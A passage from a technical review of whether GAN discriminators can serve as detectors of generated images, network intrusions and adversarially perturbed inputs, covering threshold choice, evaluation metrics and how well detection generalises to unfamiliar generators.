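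The AUROC depends on neither the threshold nor the share of inputs that are attacks. This makes it useful for comparing detectors, but an operator has to choose one threshold to run the system. *SAGEGAN* reports the AUROC separately from the balanced accuracy, which depends on the chosen threshold.

Much of the full area comes from false positive rates that nobody would accept. Wang and colleagues therefore measure only the part of the area up to a false positive rate of 20%, which they call pAUC-0.2:

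$$\text{pAUC-0.2} = \int_0^{0.2} d(f)\,df.$$

A perfect detector has $d = 1$ throughout and gets 0.2. A detector that guesses at random has $d = f$, so it gets the area of a triangle, 0.2 × 0.2 / 2 = 0.02. Dividing the pAUC-0.2 by 0.2 gives the average detection rate over this range. The first bell-curve discriminator in the previous section, with real data at N(0,1) and fakes at N(1,1), has an AUROC of 0.76 and a pAUC-0.2 of about 0.073, which is an average detection rate of 36%. Wang and colleagues' discriminator-based detector gets a pAUC-0.2 between 0.18 and 0.20 on MNIST (handwritten digits) and CIFAR-10 when the attacker doesn't know about it.

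Averaging still hides some differences that matter. One detector might catch 75% of attacks at every false positive rate above zero, while another catches none until the false positive rate reaches 5% and all of them after that. Both have a pAUC-0.2 of 0.15, but only the first is useful at a false positive rate of 1%. Even the 20% limit is generous when attacks are rare. With 9,900 legitimate inputs and 100 attacks, as in the first example, it would allow 1,980 false alarms for at most 100 real ones. Arp and colleagues recommend stopping the curve at a false positive rate that the operator could handle.

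### Four threshold rules

The bell-curve discriminator shows how much the choice of threshold matters. We use its logit, $0.5 - x$, as the score, so flagging low scores means flagging every input above some value of $x$. The table compares four threshold rules from the literature. The last column applies the same thresholds to a better generator that produces N(0.5,1), halfway between the old fakes and the real data.

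| Rule | Flags $x$ above | False positive rate | Detection rate | Accuracy, half fakes | Accuracy, 1% fakes | Detection rate, better generator |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probability of 0.5 | 0.5 | 31% | 69% | 69% | 69% | 50% |
| 5% false positives on clean data | 1.64 | 5% | 26% | 60% | 94% | 13% |
| Mean clean score | 0 | 50% | 84% | 67% | 50% | 69% |
| Mean score of known fakes | 1 | 16% | 50% | 67% | 84% | 31% |

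Every row uses the same discriminator. The rule with the lowest accuracy on the evenly split test set has the highest accuracy when fakes are rare, although it catches only a quarter of them.

The default threshold of 0.5 assumes that the score is a true probability, that real and fake inputs are equally common, and that a missed fake is as bad as a false alarm. If only 1% of inputs are fake, the threshold that gives the highest accuracy is 0.01. At that threshold, the bell-curve detector would flag only inputs above about 5.1 and catch roughly one fake in 47,000, so at its most accurate it behaves almost exactly like a detector that never flags anything. Keeping 0.5 here makes sense if a missed fake is 99 times as bad as a false alarm. That may be realistic, but few papers argue for it.

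The default also fails when the fakes change. In *Your AI-Generated Image Detector Can Secretly Achieve SOTA Accuracy, If Calibrated*, Yang, Goenawan and colleagues (2026) found that classifiers trained to recognise AI-generated images tended to label fakes from unfamiliar generators as real, even on balanced test sets. The scores of the new fakes had moved towards those of real images, so 0.5 no longer separated the two well. In the notation used here, the best correction to the logit combines the log ratio between the new and old densities of fakes at $x$ with a constant for any change in the share of fakes.

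Yang and colleagues assume that the first part is roughly constant as well. If so, adding a single number to every logit corrects the threshold. They estimate that number from a small sample of the new data, with or without labels. This can help when the new fakes still score lower than real images on average. It can't repair the ranking, because every score shifts by the same amount. It may also be hard to use for rare attacks, since an unlabelled sample of 200 inputs would contain only about two attacks.

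The operator can set the threshold by choosing a tolerable false positive rate, say 5%. They score a set of clean inputs not used in training and place the threshold so that 5% of them fall below it. Wang and colleagues point out that this requires no attacked examples. The detection rate at that threshold then depends on the discriminator.

The number of clean inputs limits how low the target false positive rate can be. *Distribution-free false-alarm calibration and chance-corrected spatial evaluation for industrial anomaly detection* (2026) notes that 150 normal images can't guarantee a rate of 1% with 95% confidence. The most cautious threshold they allow is the lowest score among them. But there is a 22% chance ($0.99^{150}$) that none of them comes from the lowest-scoring 1% of clean data, in which case the threshold would flag more than 1% of clean inputs. A 1% guarantee takes at least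 299 clean images, compared with 59 for 5%. The images must also be independent, so multiple photographs of the same object count for less than the same number of independent images.

Future clean inputs also have to resemble the calibration set. *Spatio-Temporal Attention Graph Neural Network* (2026), which sets an anomaly detector's threshold this way, states this resemblance as a condition of its guarantee. Its target is one false alarm per thousand readings, or about one every three hours with a reading every ten seconds. If the real data in the bell-curve example moved half a unit to the right, perhaps because of a new camera, the false positive rate would rise from 5% to 13%. The operator would notice the extra alarms and could recalibrate on new clean data.

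A change in the attacks is harder to notice. With the better generator, this rule catches 13% of fakes instead of 26%. If 1% of inputs are fake, the share of all inputs flagged falls only from 5.2% to 5.1%. *Robustness of AI-Art Detectors under Generator Shift* (2026) describes the same risk for detectors of AI-generated art. These detectors keep a fixed threshold and have no labelled images from future generators, so the number of missed fakes can grow without anyone noticing.

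Setting the threshold at the mean clean score also requires only clean data, but the operator doesn't choose the false positive rate, which depends on the shape of the score distribution. If the distribution is symmetric, the detector flags half of all clean inputs. If 90% of clean inputs score 0.95 and the rest score 0.05, the mean is 0.86 and the detector flags 10%. A shift in the clean scores causes the same problem as before.

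Santhanam and Grnarova propose attacking the classifier with any convenient method, such as FGSM, and using the mean discriminator score of the resulting images as the threshold. They reason that if different attacks produce images in the same region, the discriminator will score them similarly, so a threshold set with one attack will work for others. If the scores are symmetric around their mean, however, the threshold misses half the images from the attack used to set it. They also mention a generalised average that can move the threshold towards the highest attack score. This would catch more attacks, but a single outlier could then have a large effect on the threshold.

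The choice of attack seems to matter, because in their results, attacks that reduced the classifier's accuracy more tended to get lower scores. A threshold set with a damaging attack would therefore probably be too low for a milder one. The rule also ignores the scores of clean images, and their discriminator gave some real CIFAR-10 images low scores.

Choosing a threshold on the test data is a separate problem that can affect any of these rules. Arp and colleagues warn that it makes results too optimistic, because an operator can't know the best threshold for inputs that haven't arrived yet. Choosing the threshold on a separate validation set avoids this.

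### One discriminator per digit

Smutny (2025) used the mean clean score to look for tampered images in training data. Images collected from the internet may include some that an attacker has mislabelled or altered, and training on those can damage a classifier. Smutny trained a separate GAN for each of the ten digits in MNIST, using 1,000 images of that digit, and kept the discriminators. Each discriminator was supposed to recognise its own digit and give low scores to anything else. Smutny left out the final step that squeezes the output between 0 and 1, because with it most images, correct or mislabelled, often scored around 0.99.

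To test detection of mislabelled images, Smutny compared the scores of 500 images of the right digit with those of 4,500 images of other digits. The discriminator for 0 separated the two groups clearly, and most of the others did so less well. The discriminator for 4 gave higher scores to 1s and 9s than to 4s, so no threshold could have made it useful against those two digits.

In the test with perturbed images, every image showed the right digit. Smutny set each threshold at the mean score of a separate group of clean images, then tested the discriminator on 1,000 clean and 1,000 perturbed images at several values of ε. With a threshold of 0, the discriminators had detected almost no perturbed images until ε reached 0.1. With the new thresholds, they detected all of them once ε reached about 0.2 or 0.3, depending on the digit. This variation, reported in the results section, explains why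 the abstract gives 0.20 and the discussion gives 0.3. The figure for all ten digits is 0.3. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, as is usual for MNIST, that is nearly ten times the 8/255 budget common for colour photographs.

Detecting every perturbed image is less impressive than it sounds, because the detection rate doesn't count false positives. Smutny mentions a steady number of them but plots the number without stating it. If the clean scores were roughly symmetric, about 500 of the 1,000 clean images scored below the clean mean and were wrongly flagged. The detector would then have correctly classified all 1,000 perturbed images and about 500 clean ones, for an accuracy of 75% and a precision of 67%. With 1% of images perturbed, the same rates would give an accuracy of about 50% and a precision of 2%.

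The threshold also makes the results at small perturbations look better than they are. An image with a negligible change scores almost the same as the original, so the detector flags about half of such images even if it has learned very little. The detection rate in this test has to be well above 50% to show that the detector can recognize perturbed images.

Smutny argues that false positives do little harm in this setting, because a person can review the flagged images or throw them away. That may be reasonable for a small, important class with plenty of spare data, although discarding the lower-scoring half would also remove many of the more unusual clean examples. But a discriminator that screens inputs for a working classifier can't reject half of the legitimate ones. Smutny recommends discriminators only as a first layer alongside other methods, and suggests choosing the threshold from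 an ROC curve for the smallest perturbation that matters. That would give better control, but it requires examples of the attack.

### Fixed cut-offs in traffic detectors

*GIDS* (Seo, Song and Kim, 2019) describes an early network-traffic detector that uses one threshold for several kinds of attack. It monitors the internal network of a car, where the parts exchange about 2,000 short messages a second and don't check who sent them. Seo, Song and Kim turned each group of 64 message identifiers into a small image and trained a GAN on normal traffic. Its discriminator flags an image that scores below 0.1, a threshold they chose by experiment. They list a training set and a test set but no separate validation set, so the test data may have influenced their choice.

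| Attack | Detection rate | Precision | Accuracy | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flooding with top-priority messages | 99.6% | 96.8% | 97.9% | 0.999 |
| Random messages | 99.5% | 97.3% | 98.0% | 0.999 |
| False engine speed | 99.0% | 98.3% | 98.0% | 0.999 |
| False gear | 96.5% | 98.1% | 96.2% | 0.996 |

Seo and colleagues give the number of attack images, between about 17,000 and 32,500 for each type, but not the number of normal images or the false positive rate. Both can be estimated. For the flooding attack, the detection rate and precision imply about 560 false alarms, and the accuracy then implies about 13,000 normal images. The other rows give similar numbers, so the false positive rate was probably between 4% and 5%.

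At that rate, a car producing 30 images a second would raise more than one false alarm every second of normal driving. The high precision in the table comes from test sets in which well over half of the images contained an attack. GIDS also has another discriminator, trained on known attacks, and flags an image if either discriminator does, which can only add to the false alarms. That discriminator also barely generalised. After training on the flooding attack, it caught 99.9% of that attack and none of the other types.

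*Semi-Supervised Adversarial Learning Framework for Controller Area Network Bus Intrusion Detection* (Kim, Im and colleagues, 2026) uses data from the same car. Its discriminator learned from labelled attacks as well as normal traffic and generated fakes, so it is not purely a retained discriminator. It outputs the probability of an attack, and the researchers flag anything above 0.5 without adjusting the threshold for each attack. In each experiment, they withheld one of the four attack types from training and tested on it. Accuracy on the withheld attack averaged 99.73%, and F1 averaged 99.63%.

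The same backward calculation gives a false positive rate of roughly 0.1% to 0.2%, far lower than GIDS's. For non-overlapping groups of 64 messages, this would still mean one to three false alarms a minute. Kim and colleagues didn't tune the threshold, but they chose the group size of 64 using the same results they report as final. Group size mattered, because with groups of 16 messages the detector caught only 32% of withheld flooding attacks, although its accuracy was 79%. All the data come from one car, so it isn't clear whether a threshold of 0.5 would suit another car model.

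A fixed threshold can also make a good detector look useless. In *Diff-DDoS*, Hussain, Tang and colleagues (2026) trained an ordinary neural network, not a GAN discriminator, to find attacks in mobile phone activity across 81 areas of Milan. They made realistic attacks with a diffusion model, which generates data by removing noise step by step, and retrained the detector on them. Their main results use a threshold of 0.5, again with high scores indicating an attack. For floods of text messages, F1 was only 4.8% on a set of 84 attacked snapshots because nearly all the scores were below 0.5. But the AUROC on the same snapshots was 1.0, meaning that every attacked area scored higher than every normal one.

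Hussain and colleagues then used 84 other attacked snapshots to choose a threshold of 0.05. This raised F1 to 99.6% with no false positives. A higher threshold can't add false positives, so at 0.5 the detector must have found only about 2.5% of the attacked areas. Those snapshots all contained an attack, so the absence of false positives applies to normal areas within attacked snapshots and is weaker evidence about ordinary traffic.

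For another attack, 0.5 was too low. The retrained detector caught every area with an older, cruder kind of simulated internet attack, but about half of the areas it flagged were normal, and F1 was 67%. Raising the threshold to 0.99 increased F1 to 86%. An operator who doesn't know which attack is coming can't choose between 0.05 and 0.99, which is the reason Hussain and colleagues give for treating 0.5 as the default in deployment. Their calibrated results show how well the detector could do with the right threshold, but an operator would need labelled examples of the attack to find that threshold.

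### What a paper needs to report

The detection rate and the false positive rate at the chosen threshold are the most useful figures to report, because readers can use them to calculate accuracy and precision for any share of attacks. They can't do this from an accuracy figure alone. A paper that reports accuracy also needs to give the numbers of attacked and clean inputs in the test, and preferably the share of attacks expected in use. Readers also need the counts to judge how certain the rates are. If a detector raises no false alarms on 100 clean images, its actual false positive rate could still be almost 3%, which would be far too high for many systems.

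Readers also need to know how the researchers set the threshold, which data they used to set it, and whether they used the same threshold for every attack. The same discriminator can give very different results depending on whether its threshold was set on clean data or tuned on the tested attack, as the text-message floods show.

The description of the attack should include the method, the perturbation budget with its pixel scale, what the attacker knew about the detector, and which perturbed inputs were counted. Wang and colleagues include only those that made the classifier choose the attacker's label, whereas Santhanam and Grnarova's score distributions include perturbed images that the classifier still got right. Detecting those harmless images can raise the detection rate without preventing any wrong answers. For the two-layer defence, the paper should therefore also give the system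 defeat rate, which counts only attacks that pass the detector and fool the classifier, and the false positive rate at which it was measured.

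## Telling real data from generated data

A discriminator can be good at recognising fakes from its own generator. On fakes from other sources, discriminators kept after GAN training range from about 69% accuracy, on test sets that are half real and half fake, to little better than guessing. Detectors trained on fakes similar to those they are tested on do much better, but they also have trouble with unfamiliar generators.

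### Fakes from three sources

An operator may receive fakes from the generator the discriminator trained against, from another GAN, or from a different kind of generator, such as a diffusion model. The discriminator's own generator is the easiest to test on because it can supply as many fakes as needed, but the result is weak evidence of how well the discriminator detects fakes from the other two sources.

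The bell-curve discriminator from the earlier sections shows why. It learned to separate real data, N(0,1), from fakes that lie too far to the right, N(1,1), and at a threshold of 0.5 it flags every input above 0.5. Suppose that another GAN errs to the left, and that a diffusion model gets the average right but produces too little variety. (Both curves are made up.)

| Source of the fakes | Distribution | Detection rate | AUROC |
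|---|---|---|---|
| The discriminator's own generator | N(1,1) | 69% | 0.76 |
| Another GAN | N(−1,1) | 7% | 0.24 |
| Diffusion model | N(0,0.5²) | 16% | 0.50 |

The discriminator flags 31% of real data in every row, which is a higher rate than for fakes from either unfamiliar source. A different threshold would not fix this. Reversing the score would help with the other GAN, but it would ruin detection of the original fakes, and the operator would have to know which generator was in use.

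A discriminator can also have a very high detection rate on its own generator's output because the generator is poor. *A Review of Deep Learning-based Approaches for Deepfake Content Detection* (2022) describes a GAN trained on celebrity faces whose discriminator eventually detected 100% of fakes. By the density formula, this is possible only if the fakes hardly overlap with the real data.

### Why the discriminator learns only some flaws

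At each update, the discriminator trains on the generator's current output. Once the generator corrects a flaw, that flaw disappears from the training data, and nothing in training preserves the discriminator's ability to detect it. The flaws that remain at the end are those that the discriminator's feedback did not lead the generator to correct.

Pathak and Dufour (2023), in *Sequential training of GANs against GAN-classifiers reveals correlated "knowledge gaps"*, studied these remaining flaws. They trained many copies of StyleGAN2, a GAN that produces realistic faces, on the same photographs from different random starting points. They then froze the generators and trained new classifiers on their output. Classifiers trained on 15 copies detected 99.3% of fakes from copies not used in their training, and correctly identified at least 95% of real photographs. Each generator had already finished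 training against its own discriminator, so the discriminators had left many flaws that a new network could find.

A classifier trained on fakes from one copy of the GAN did not reliably recognise fakes from the others, even though all the copies had the same architecture and training data. A retained discriminator may have the same weakness, because it has trained against only one generator. With handwritten digits and a simpler GAN, however, training on one copy gave good results, and training on two or more gave almost perfect ones.

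Pathak and Dufour then trained new StyleGAN2 generators to fool one of the classifiers as well as their own discriminators. Image quality stayed the same by a standard measure, but the first-round classifiers recognised only 2.8% of the new fakes. New classifiers trained on the second-round generators recognised 99.6% of second-round fakes and 0.0% of first-round ones. Generators can therefore produce equally good images with almost entirely different flaws, and a network that has learned one set of flaws may miss the other completely.

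In a variation, each round of generators had to fool only the previous round's classifier. The generators went back to older flaws, which classifiers from two rounds earlier could easily detect. Something similar could happen in ordinary GAN training if the discriminator forgets a flaw that the generator later brings back, although Pathak and Dufour tested separate classifiers, not the discriminators.

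Individual generators also leave their own traces. In *On the Exploitation of Deepfake Model Recognition*, Guarnera, Giudice and colleagues (2022) made 50 slightly different generator models and trained a network to identify which one had produced an image. The network was right more than 96% of the time. A detector can learn traces that many generators share or traces specific to one generator, and training against a single generator does not favor the shared ones.

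### Retained discriminators on unfamiliar fakes

*Deepfake Detection using GAN Discriminators* (Aduwala, Arigala and colleagues, 2021) tested the idea on deepfake videos, in which one person's features replace another's. The researchers trained a GAN and used its discriminator as a detector, with MesoNet, an existing deepfake detector, as the baseline. They tried several discriminator designs on several datasets, and also combined multiple discriminators into one system.

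*A Review of Deep Learning-based Approaches for Deepfake Content Detection* reports that the discriminator trained alone before training together with the generator. The data included videos from the Deepfake Detection Challenge, celebrity photographs, and faces generated by StyleGAN. The best accuracy was 92%, but accuracy was low on datasets not used in training. Combining discriminators did not solve the problem, and Aduwala and colleagues concluded that the discriminators perform poorly on videos from unknown sources. The discriminators may well have made the same mistakes, which would limit the benefit of combining them.

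Face-swap videos are a hard test for a discriminator because most of each frame is genuine footage. More recently, Kim, Han and colleagues (2026) used a wider range of fakes in *CIPHER*. They trained ProGAN, an earlier face generator, on 30,000 celebrity photographs from the CelebA-HQ dataset and kept the discriminator. They tested it on fakes from nine other sources, including face-editing GANs and the image generator DALL-E 3. They also fine-tuned a second version of the discriminator on 15,000 new real photographs and 15,000 fakes from a diffusion model.

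The table gives average accuracy over the nine sources, with three different sets of real photographs on the other side of the test.

| Detector | CelebA-HQ | IMDB-WIKI | "Real Person" set |
|---|---|---|---|
| ProGAN discriminator | 68.7% | 68.3% | 52.7% |
| Same discriminator, fine-tuned on diffusion fakes | 45.1% | 66.0% | 39.7% |
| Best of six existing detectors | 65.2% | 62.6% | 78.4% |

The results in the first two columns are mildly encouraging. The discriminator learned something that carried over to other generators, and it beat all six existing detectors on average. Its best result with the CelebA-HQ photographs was 82% on DALL-E 3, which is less like ProGAN than the face-editing GANs are. But the first two test sets appear to be about half real, so an average of 69% is weak. The fine-tuning meant to improve the discriminator also lowered its accuracy with all three sets of photographs.

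The third column is harder to trust. One existing detector's accuracy fell from 82% to 4% when the real photographs changed, even though the fakes came from the same source. Replacing the real half of an evenly split test set can lower accuracy by at most 50 percentage points, so something else must also have changed, perhaps the labels or the share of fakes.

Kim, Han and colleagues give a headline F1 score of 74.3%, which is for the fine-tuned discriminator with the IMDB-WIKI photographs, the most favourable of the three sets. This is a small improvement on the 67% that a detector would get by flagging everything in an evenly split test set. The accuracy behind this score is also uncertain, because the nine results average 69.7% instead of the stated 66.0%. One of them, 100% on OpenForensics, is probably a misprint for 67%.

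Even with familiar photographs, the score can depend on things that have little to do with whether an image is real. *Examining Pathological Bias in a Generative Adversarial Network Discriminator* (2024) describes using the discriminator of StyleGAN3, a later version of StyleGAN2, to score a large set of real face photographs. Scores rose steadily with brightness, and the lowest-scoring images were all dark. According to the paper, this was not because bright photographs were especially common. Under the density formula, another possible explanation is that the generator produced dark faces too often. Either way, a system that flags low scores would wrongly reject dark photographs more often than bright ones. The paper also found a bias towards lighter skin.

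Ordinary diffusion models don't need a discriminator, but developers use one to train some faster versions that generate an image in a few steps. *Adversarial Diffusion Distillation*, for example, combines guidance from a large diffusion model with an adversarial loss to train a model that needs only one to four steps. An operator who kept the discriminator would have a network trained on diffusion fakes. There seems to be no published test of such a discriminator as a detector. It would also have trained against a single generator whose output kept changing, so there is little reason to expect it to generalise better than a GAN's discriminator.

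### Detectors built for the purpose

Purpose-built detectors have a simpler training task. The generators are frozen, so their flaws stay in the training data while the detector learns them. Engineers can include fakes from many generators and compress, blur or resize images during training so that the detector learns to cope with these changes.

*RAID* (Eddoubi, Ricker and colleagues, 2025) mainly studies attacks on such detectors, but first tests them on unaltered images. The test set had 4,800 real photographs and 19,200 fakes from four diffusion models (three versions of Stable Diffusion, and DeepFloyd IF). Each fake had the same file format and compression strength as the matching real photograph, so a detector couldn't use differences in compression to tell them apart.

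They tested several published detectors as their designers had released them, then retrained some on other fakes from the same four generators.

| Detector design | AUROC as published | AUROC after retraining |
|---|---|---|
| Standard image network, originally trained on ProGAN fakes | 0.46 | 0.99 |
| Similar network that preserves more fine detail | 0.91 | 0.99 |
| Simple classifier using features from CLIP | 0.68 | 0.95 |
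| Network that examines patches of 9 by 9 pixels | 0.45 | 0.84 |

(CLIP is a large model trained to match images with captions.)

The first row is the most relevant to retained discriminators. The published detector was trained on many ProGAN fakes with varied image processing, but did slightly worse than guessing on diffusion images. A detector with the same design and suitable training data was almost perfect. *Beyond Known Fakes* (2025) describes the same pattern in earlier research, where detectors trained on ProGAN images can recognise fakes from other GANs, but those trained only on GAN images struggle with images from diffusion models.

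A classifier trained on several generators may still fail to detect fakes from a new one. *Securing Deep Generative Models with Universal Adversarial Signature* (2023) describes a classifier trained to detect faces generated by StyleGAN2 and two diffusion models. It was at least 99.7% accurate on each generator when trained on all three, but when the researchers left one out, its accuracy on that generator was between 49.8% and 51.6%. Training on fakes from one diffusion model didn't help the classifier recognise fakes from the other, so generators of the same type don't necessarily share flaws.

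The six existing detectors in Kim, Han and colleagues' comparison had similar trouble. Their reported accuracies on standard benchmarks were 94% to 99%, but their averages on the nine sources with CelebA-HQ photographs ranged from 42.5% to 65.2%. A purpose-built detector's high benchmark score therefore may not carry over to fakes from other sources, just as a discriminator's score on its own generator may not, although a developer can keep adding new fakes to the detector's training data.

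Some newer methods look for properties that a wider range of generated images might share. *Layer Consistency Matters* (2026) explains that several detectors pass an image through a diffusion model and measure how well the model reconstructs it, because diffusion models usually reconstruct synthetic images more easily than real ones. Another method uses a diffusion model to make near-copies of real photographs, so a detector has to learn the traces left by generation instead of relying on the subject of the picture.

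In *Explainable Synthetic Image Detection through Diffusion Timestep Ensembling*, Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) add increasing amounts of noise to each image, which brings out differences in fine detail between real and synthetic pictures. They train several classifiers on the noisy versions and combine them. Accuracy was 98.91% on regular test images and 95.89% on a harder set. These figures are not specifically for unseen generators, but the researchers report that the method also works well on images from other diffusion models.

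In *Beyond Generation*, Zhong (2025) tries to avoid depending on any particular fakes, using a detector that learns the low-level features of real photographs and flags images that differ from them. The tests covered more than 20 generators. This approach is closer to true anomaly detection than using a discriminator kept from GAN training.

Compression and resizing make it harder to tell real data from generated data. Eddoubi and colleagues describe their effects on detectors as drastic, and suggest that they partly explain the poor results of the published versions. A detector trained on compressed material can lose little accuracy. *A Review of Deep Learning-based Approaches for Deepfake Content Detection* describes a video detector trained at medium compression that was 96% accurate at that level and 93% accurate on heavily compressed videos. However, those videos came from the same collection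 as the training data, so the test did not combine heavy compression with an unfamiliar source.

Resizing is a particular problem for a retained discriminator, which usually accepts only the image size its GAN was trained to produce. The *CIPHER* discriminator takes 64-by-64-pixel images, while the original CelebA-HQ photographs are 1,024 by 1,024. Shrinking an image that much averages each block of 256 pixels into about one pixel and removes most of the fine detail. Eddoubi and colleagues cropped their images instead, because shrinking can distort the traces that detectors rely on.

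### Generated network traffic

Network operators usually want to know whether traffic is harmful, not whether a generator produced it. A flood of messages from a hijacked computer is harmful even though all of it is real traffic, and synthetic traffic may be harmless test data.

This may be one reason why intrusion detection systems tend to use GANs differently. Alauthman, Aslam and colleagues (2026), in *Generative Adversarial Networks for Intrusion Detection Systems*, survey the field and identify five uses: producing extra training data, adversarial training and testing, detecting anomalies, creating privacy-preserving synthetic data, and generating attacks to test a network's defences. In the general design they describe, the discriminator helps improve the generator, which produces synthetic traffic, and a separate classifier decides whether an intrusion has occurred.

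In one example from the survey, Zhao and colleagues used several kinds of GAN to add synthetic traffic to CIC-IDS2017, a standard intrusion dataset with few examples of botnet traffic (traffic from networks of hijacked computers). Adding botnet traffic from a Wasserstein GAN raised the classifier's botnet detection rate from 46% to 81% and its F1 from 60% to 90%. A detection rate of 81% and an F1 of 90% together imply that nearly all of the classifier's botnet alarms were correct. An ordinary GAN gave similar gains, while one designed for tables of data helped only modestly.

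Reusing a GAN's discriminator without checking what "real" meant during training would be a mistake. If the GAN learned to imitate botnet traffic, its real examples were genuine attacks. The discriminator would tend to give such attacks high scores, so a system that accepted high-scoring inputs would let them in. GIDS, a detector for car networks, avoids this problem because its GAN trained on normal traffic, so attacks tend to get low scores.

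Alauthman and colleagues point out that attackers can also use GANs to produce harmful traffic that looks normal. A discriminator trained on normal traffic might detect some of it, but the attacker would be using a different generator, and the image results are weak in that situation. Better evidence would require tests on generators that the defender had no part in training.

Published figures in this area may also be too optimistic. In *Adversarial Defense in Cybersecurity*, Ndayipfukamiye, Ding and colleagues (2025) reviewed 185 studies of GAN-based defences and found that researchers relied too much on outdated datasets and on attacks that did not adapt to the defence. This made the defences look more effective than they would be in practice.

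### The best case for a retained discriminator

Suppose a hospital trains a GAN on one type of scan, made by one machine, and wants to keep the synthetic scans out of its archive of real ones. The data are narrow, the generator is known, and the hospital has no labelled fakes from anywhere else. The discriminator has already been trained on the right kind of data, so using it takes almost no extra work. The results for handwritten digits suggest that it might also detect the output of a retrained copy of the generator, if the generator is simple.

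But a hospital that still has the generator can produce as many labelled fakes as it likes. It could train a new classifier on them, or freeze the generator and continue training the discriminator, much as in *Old is Gold*. Pathak and Dufour's results suggest that with this extra training, the detector could find many flaws that the original discriminator missed. The hospital would need to test the detector on scans kept out of training, because a network can memorise a small set of real images.

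The hospital could also mark the synthetic scans. *Securing Deep Generative Models with Universal Adversarial Signature* describes how to fine-tune a generator so that its images carry a hidden signature that a detector looks for. The detector's accuracy was at least 99.9% for all three generators, including the two diffusion models. This works only if the generator's owner agrees to add the signature, but in this example the hospital owns the generator.

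A retained discriminator is more useful if the generator has been lost, or if its owner shares only the discriminator. The hospital then can't make new fakes, and the discriminator's weights preserve some information about the old ones. But a detector can also be trained without any GAN-generated images. *Self-supervised GAN Detector* (2021) describes one trained only on real photographs of horses. Three networks reconstruct the photographs and leave artificial traces in the copies, which stand in for fakes during training. Of the methods compared, this detector was the most accurate on images from GANs it had never encountered. The hospital could try the same approach on its real scans and compare the result with the old discriminator, if it has kept at least a few of the synthetic scans to test them on.

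## Detecting perturbed inputs when the attacker does not know about the detector

An altered photograph is harder for a discriminator to detect than a generated one, because it starts as a real image and its pixel values may change by only a few steps. All the tests below are grey-box, which should be the easy case for the defender. Even so, there is little evidence that an ordinary real-or-fake score works well. The detectors with the best results also use the classifier's label or learn from labelled attacks.

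### The off-manifold hypothesis

The case for detection depends on the idea that adversarial examples lie off the data manifold, the region that contains real pictures. *Detecting Adversarial Samples from Artifacts* (2017) explains the intuition that moving along the manifold can change what a picture shows, for example by turning a cat into a dog. An adversarial perturbation makes no meaningful change to the picture, so it must push the image off the manifold. This conclusion does not necessarily follow, because moving along the manifold can also change the lighting or pose without changing the animal.

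Song et al. (2017) tested the idea in *PixelDefend* with a PixelCNN, a network that predicts each pixel value from the ones before it. Multiplying the probabilities it assigns to the actual values gives a likelihood for the whole image. They trained it on clean CIFAR-10 images, then attacked a separate classifier with FGSM, BIM, Carlini–Wagner and DeepFool, which looks for the nearest decision boundary. With perturbations limited to 8 on the 0–255 pixel scale, the attacks systematically lowered the likelihood, although the PixelCNN had no information about the classifier or the attacks.

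The test ranks a new image's likelihood against those of the $N$ training images. If $T$ of these are no more likely than the new image, its p-value is $(T+1)/(N+1)$. For example, if $T$ is 49 and $N$ is 50,000, the p-value is about 0.1%, which is good reason to flag the image. The test worked best on attacks that make larger changes, such as FGSM and BIM, and less well on DeepFool and Carlini–Wagner.

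*Adversarial Risk and the Dangers of Evaluating Against Weak Attacks* (2018) used a PixelCNN that encoded clean CIFAR-10 test images at an average of 3.02 bits per pixel value. Less likely images take more bits. A threshold of 4.68 bits per pixel value flagged 99.7% of PGD images at the same budget of 8 and 1% of clean images. Over an image's 3,072 pixel values, the difference adds up to about 5,100 bits, so an image at the threshold is roughly $2^{5100}$ times less likely than an average one.

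This is strong evidence that a good density model can detect ordinary attacks when the attacker ignores the detector. It is weaker evidence that a retained discriminator can do the same, because an ideal discriminator's score stays the same if a perturbation lowers the image's probability by the same factor in the real data and in the generator's output.

Song and colleagues also found that random noise lowers the likelihood but reduces the classifier's accuracy far less than adversarial perturbations do. Leaving the manifold is therefore not enough to fool a classifier, and a detector based on likelihood would also flag photographs that are only noisy.

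More recent evidence comes from models that process images and text together. *GeoDetect* (2026) derives how an attack changes an embedding, the list of numbers such a model uses to represent an image. If $z$ is the clean embedding and Σ the covariance of clean embeddings, the optimal attacked embedding in this analysis is

$$z' = \lambda(\Sigma + \lambda I)^{-1} z,$$

where λ is a positive constant. The attack therefore multiplies the embedding by $\lambda/(\sigma^2+\lambda)$ in a direction where clean embeddings have variance $\sigma^2$. With λ = 1, it shrinks a direction of variance 9 to a tenth of its size and leaves a direction of variance 0.01 almost unchanged. A larger share of what remains then lies in directions that clean images rarely use. *GeoDetect* found this pattern in attacked embeddings from CLIP, a model of this kind. The derivation assumes that clean embeddings lie close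 to a manifold, so it doesn't prove the hypothesis from scratch.

The hypothesis can't fully explain adversarial examples. *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment* (2026) cites 2019 work by Stutz and colleagues, who found adversarial examples on the manifold as well. *Understanding the Limitations of Conditional Generative Models* (2019) discusses a simpler case, "adversarial spheres", in which Gilmer and colleagues fooled a model without changing the true probability of the attacked point. Even a perfect density model would give such a point the same score as the original. But most attackers don't search specifically for examples on the manifold, so a detector may still work in the grey-box setting because ordinary attacks usually leave the manifold.

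### Why the real-or-fake score may barely change

Even if ordinary attacks do leave the manifold, the discriminator still has to respond to the change. An attacker who runs PGD on the classifier changes each pixel value in a direction chosen to suit the classifier's weights, and the discriminator has different weights. In the weighted-sum example from the first section, the attack changes the classifier's sum by about 0.96. If the signs of the discriminator's weights are unrelated to the classifier's, the same perturbation acts on the discriminator like random noise and changes its sum by only about 0.02, in either direction. A logit change of that size would move a score of 0.9 to between 0.898 and 0.902.

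Real discriminators are not linear, and two networks trained on the same photographs probably share some features. A discriminator might also have learned to recognise pixel-level noise because its generator produced some. The calculation only shows that a perturbation can be very effective against the classifier while barely affecting the discriminator.

*Anomaly detection with Wasserstein GAN* (2018) quotes a more general objection from a co-author of the original GAN paper, that the discriminator is "not a generalized detector of weird things". On this view, it is useful for detecting anomalies only if the generator's output resembles them. Images from a generator that draws slightly misshapen cats don't resemble images perturbed by PGD.

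The direct evidence is mixed. *Using a GAN to Generate Adversarial Examples to Facial Image Recognition* (2021) describes a GAN whose generator altered photographs of faces to fool a recognition system. Its discriminator gave every image a score of about 0.5, altered or not. But the generator had trained against this discriminator, and GAN theory predicts a score of 0.5 when the generator succeeds. The result is therefore weaker evidence against a retained discriminator, which would face perturbations that weren't designed to fool it.

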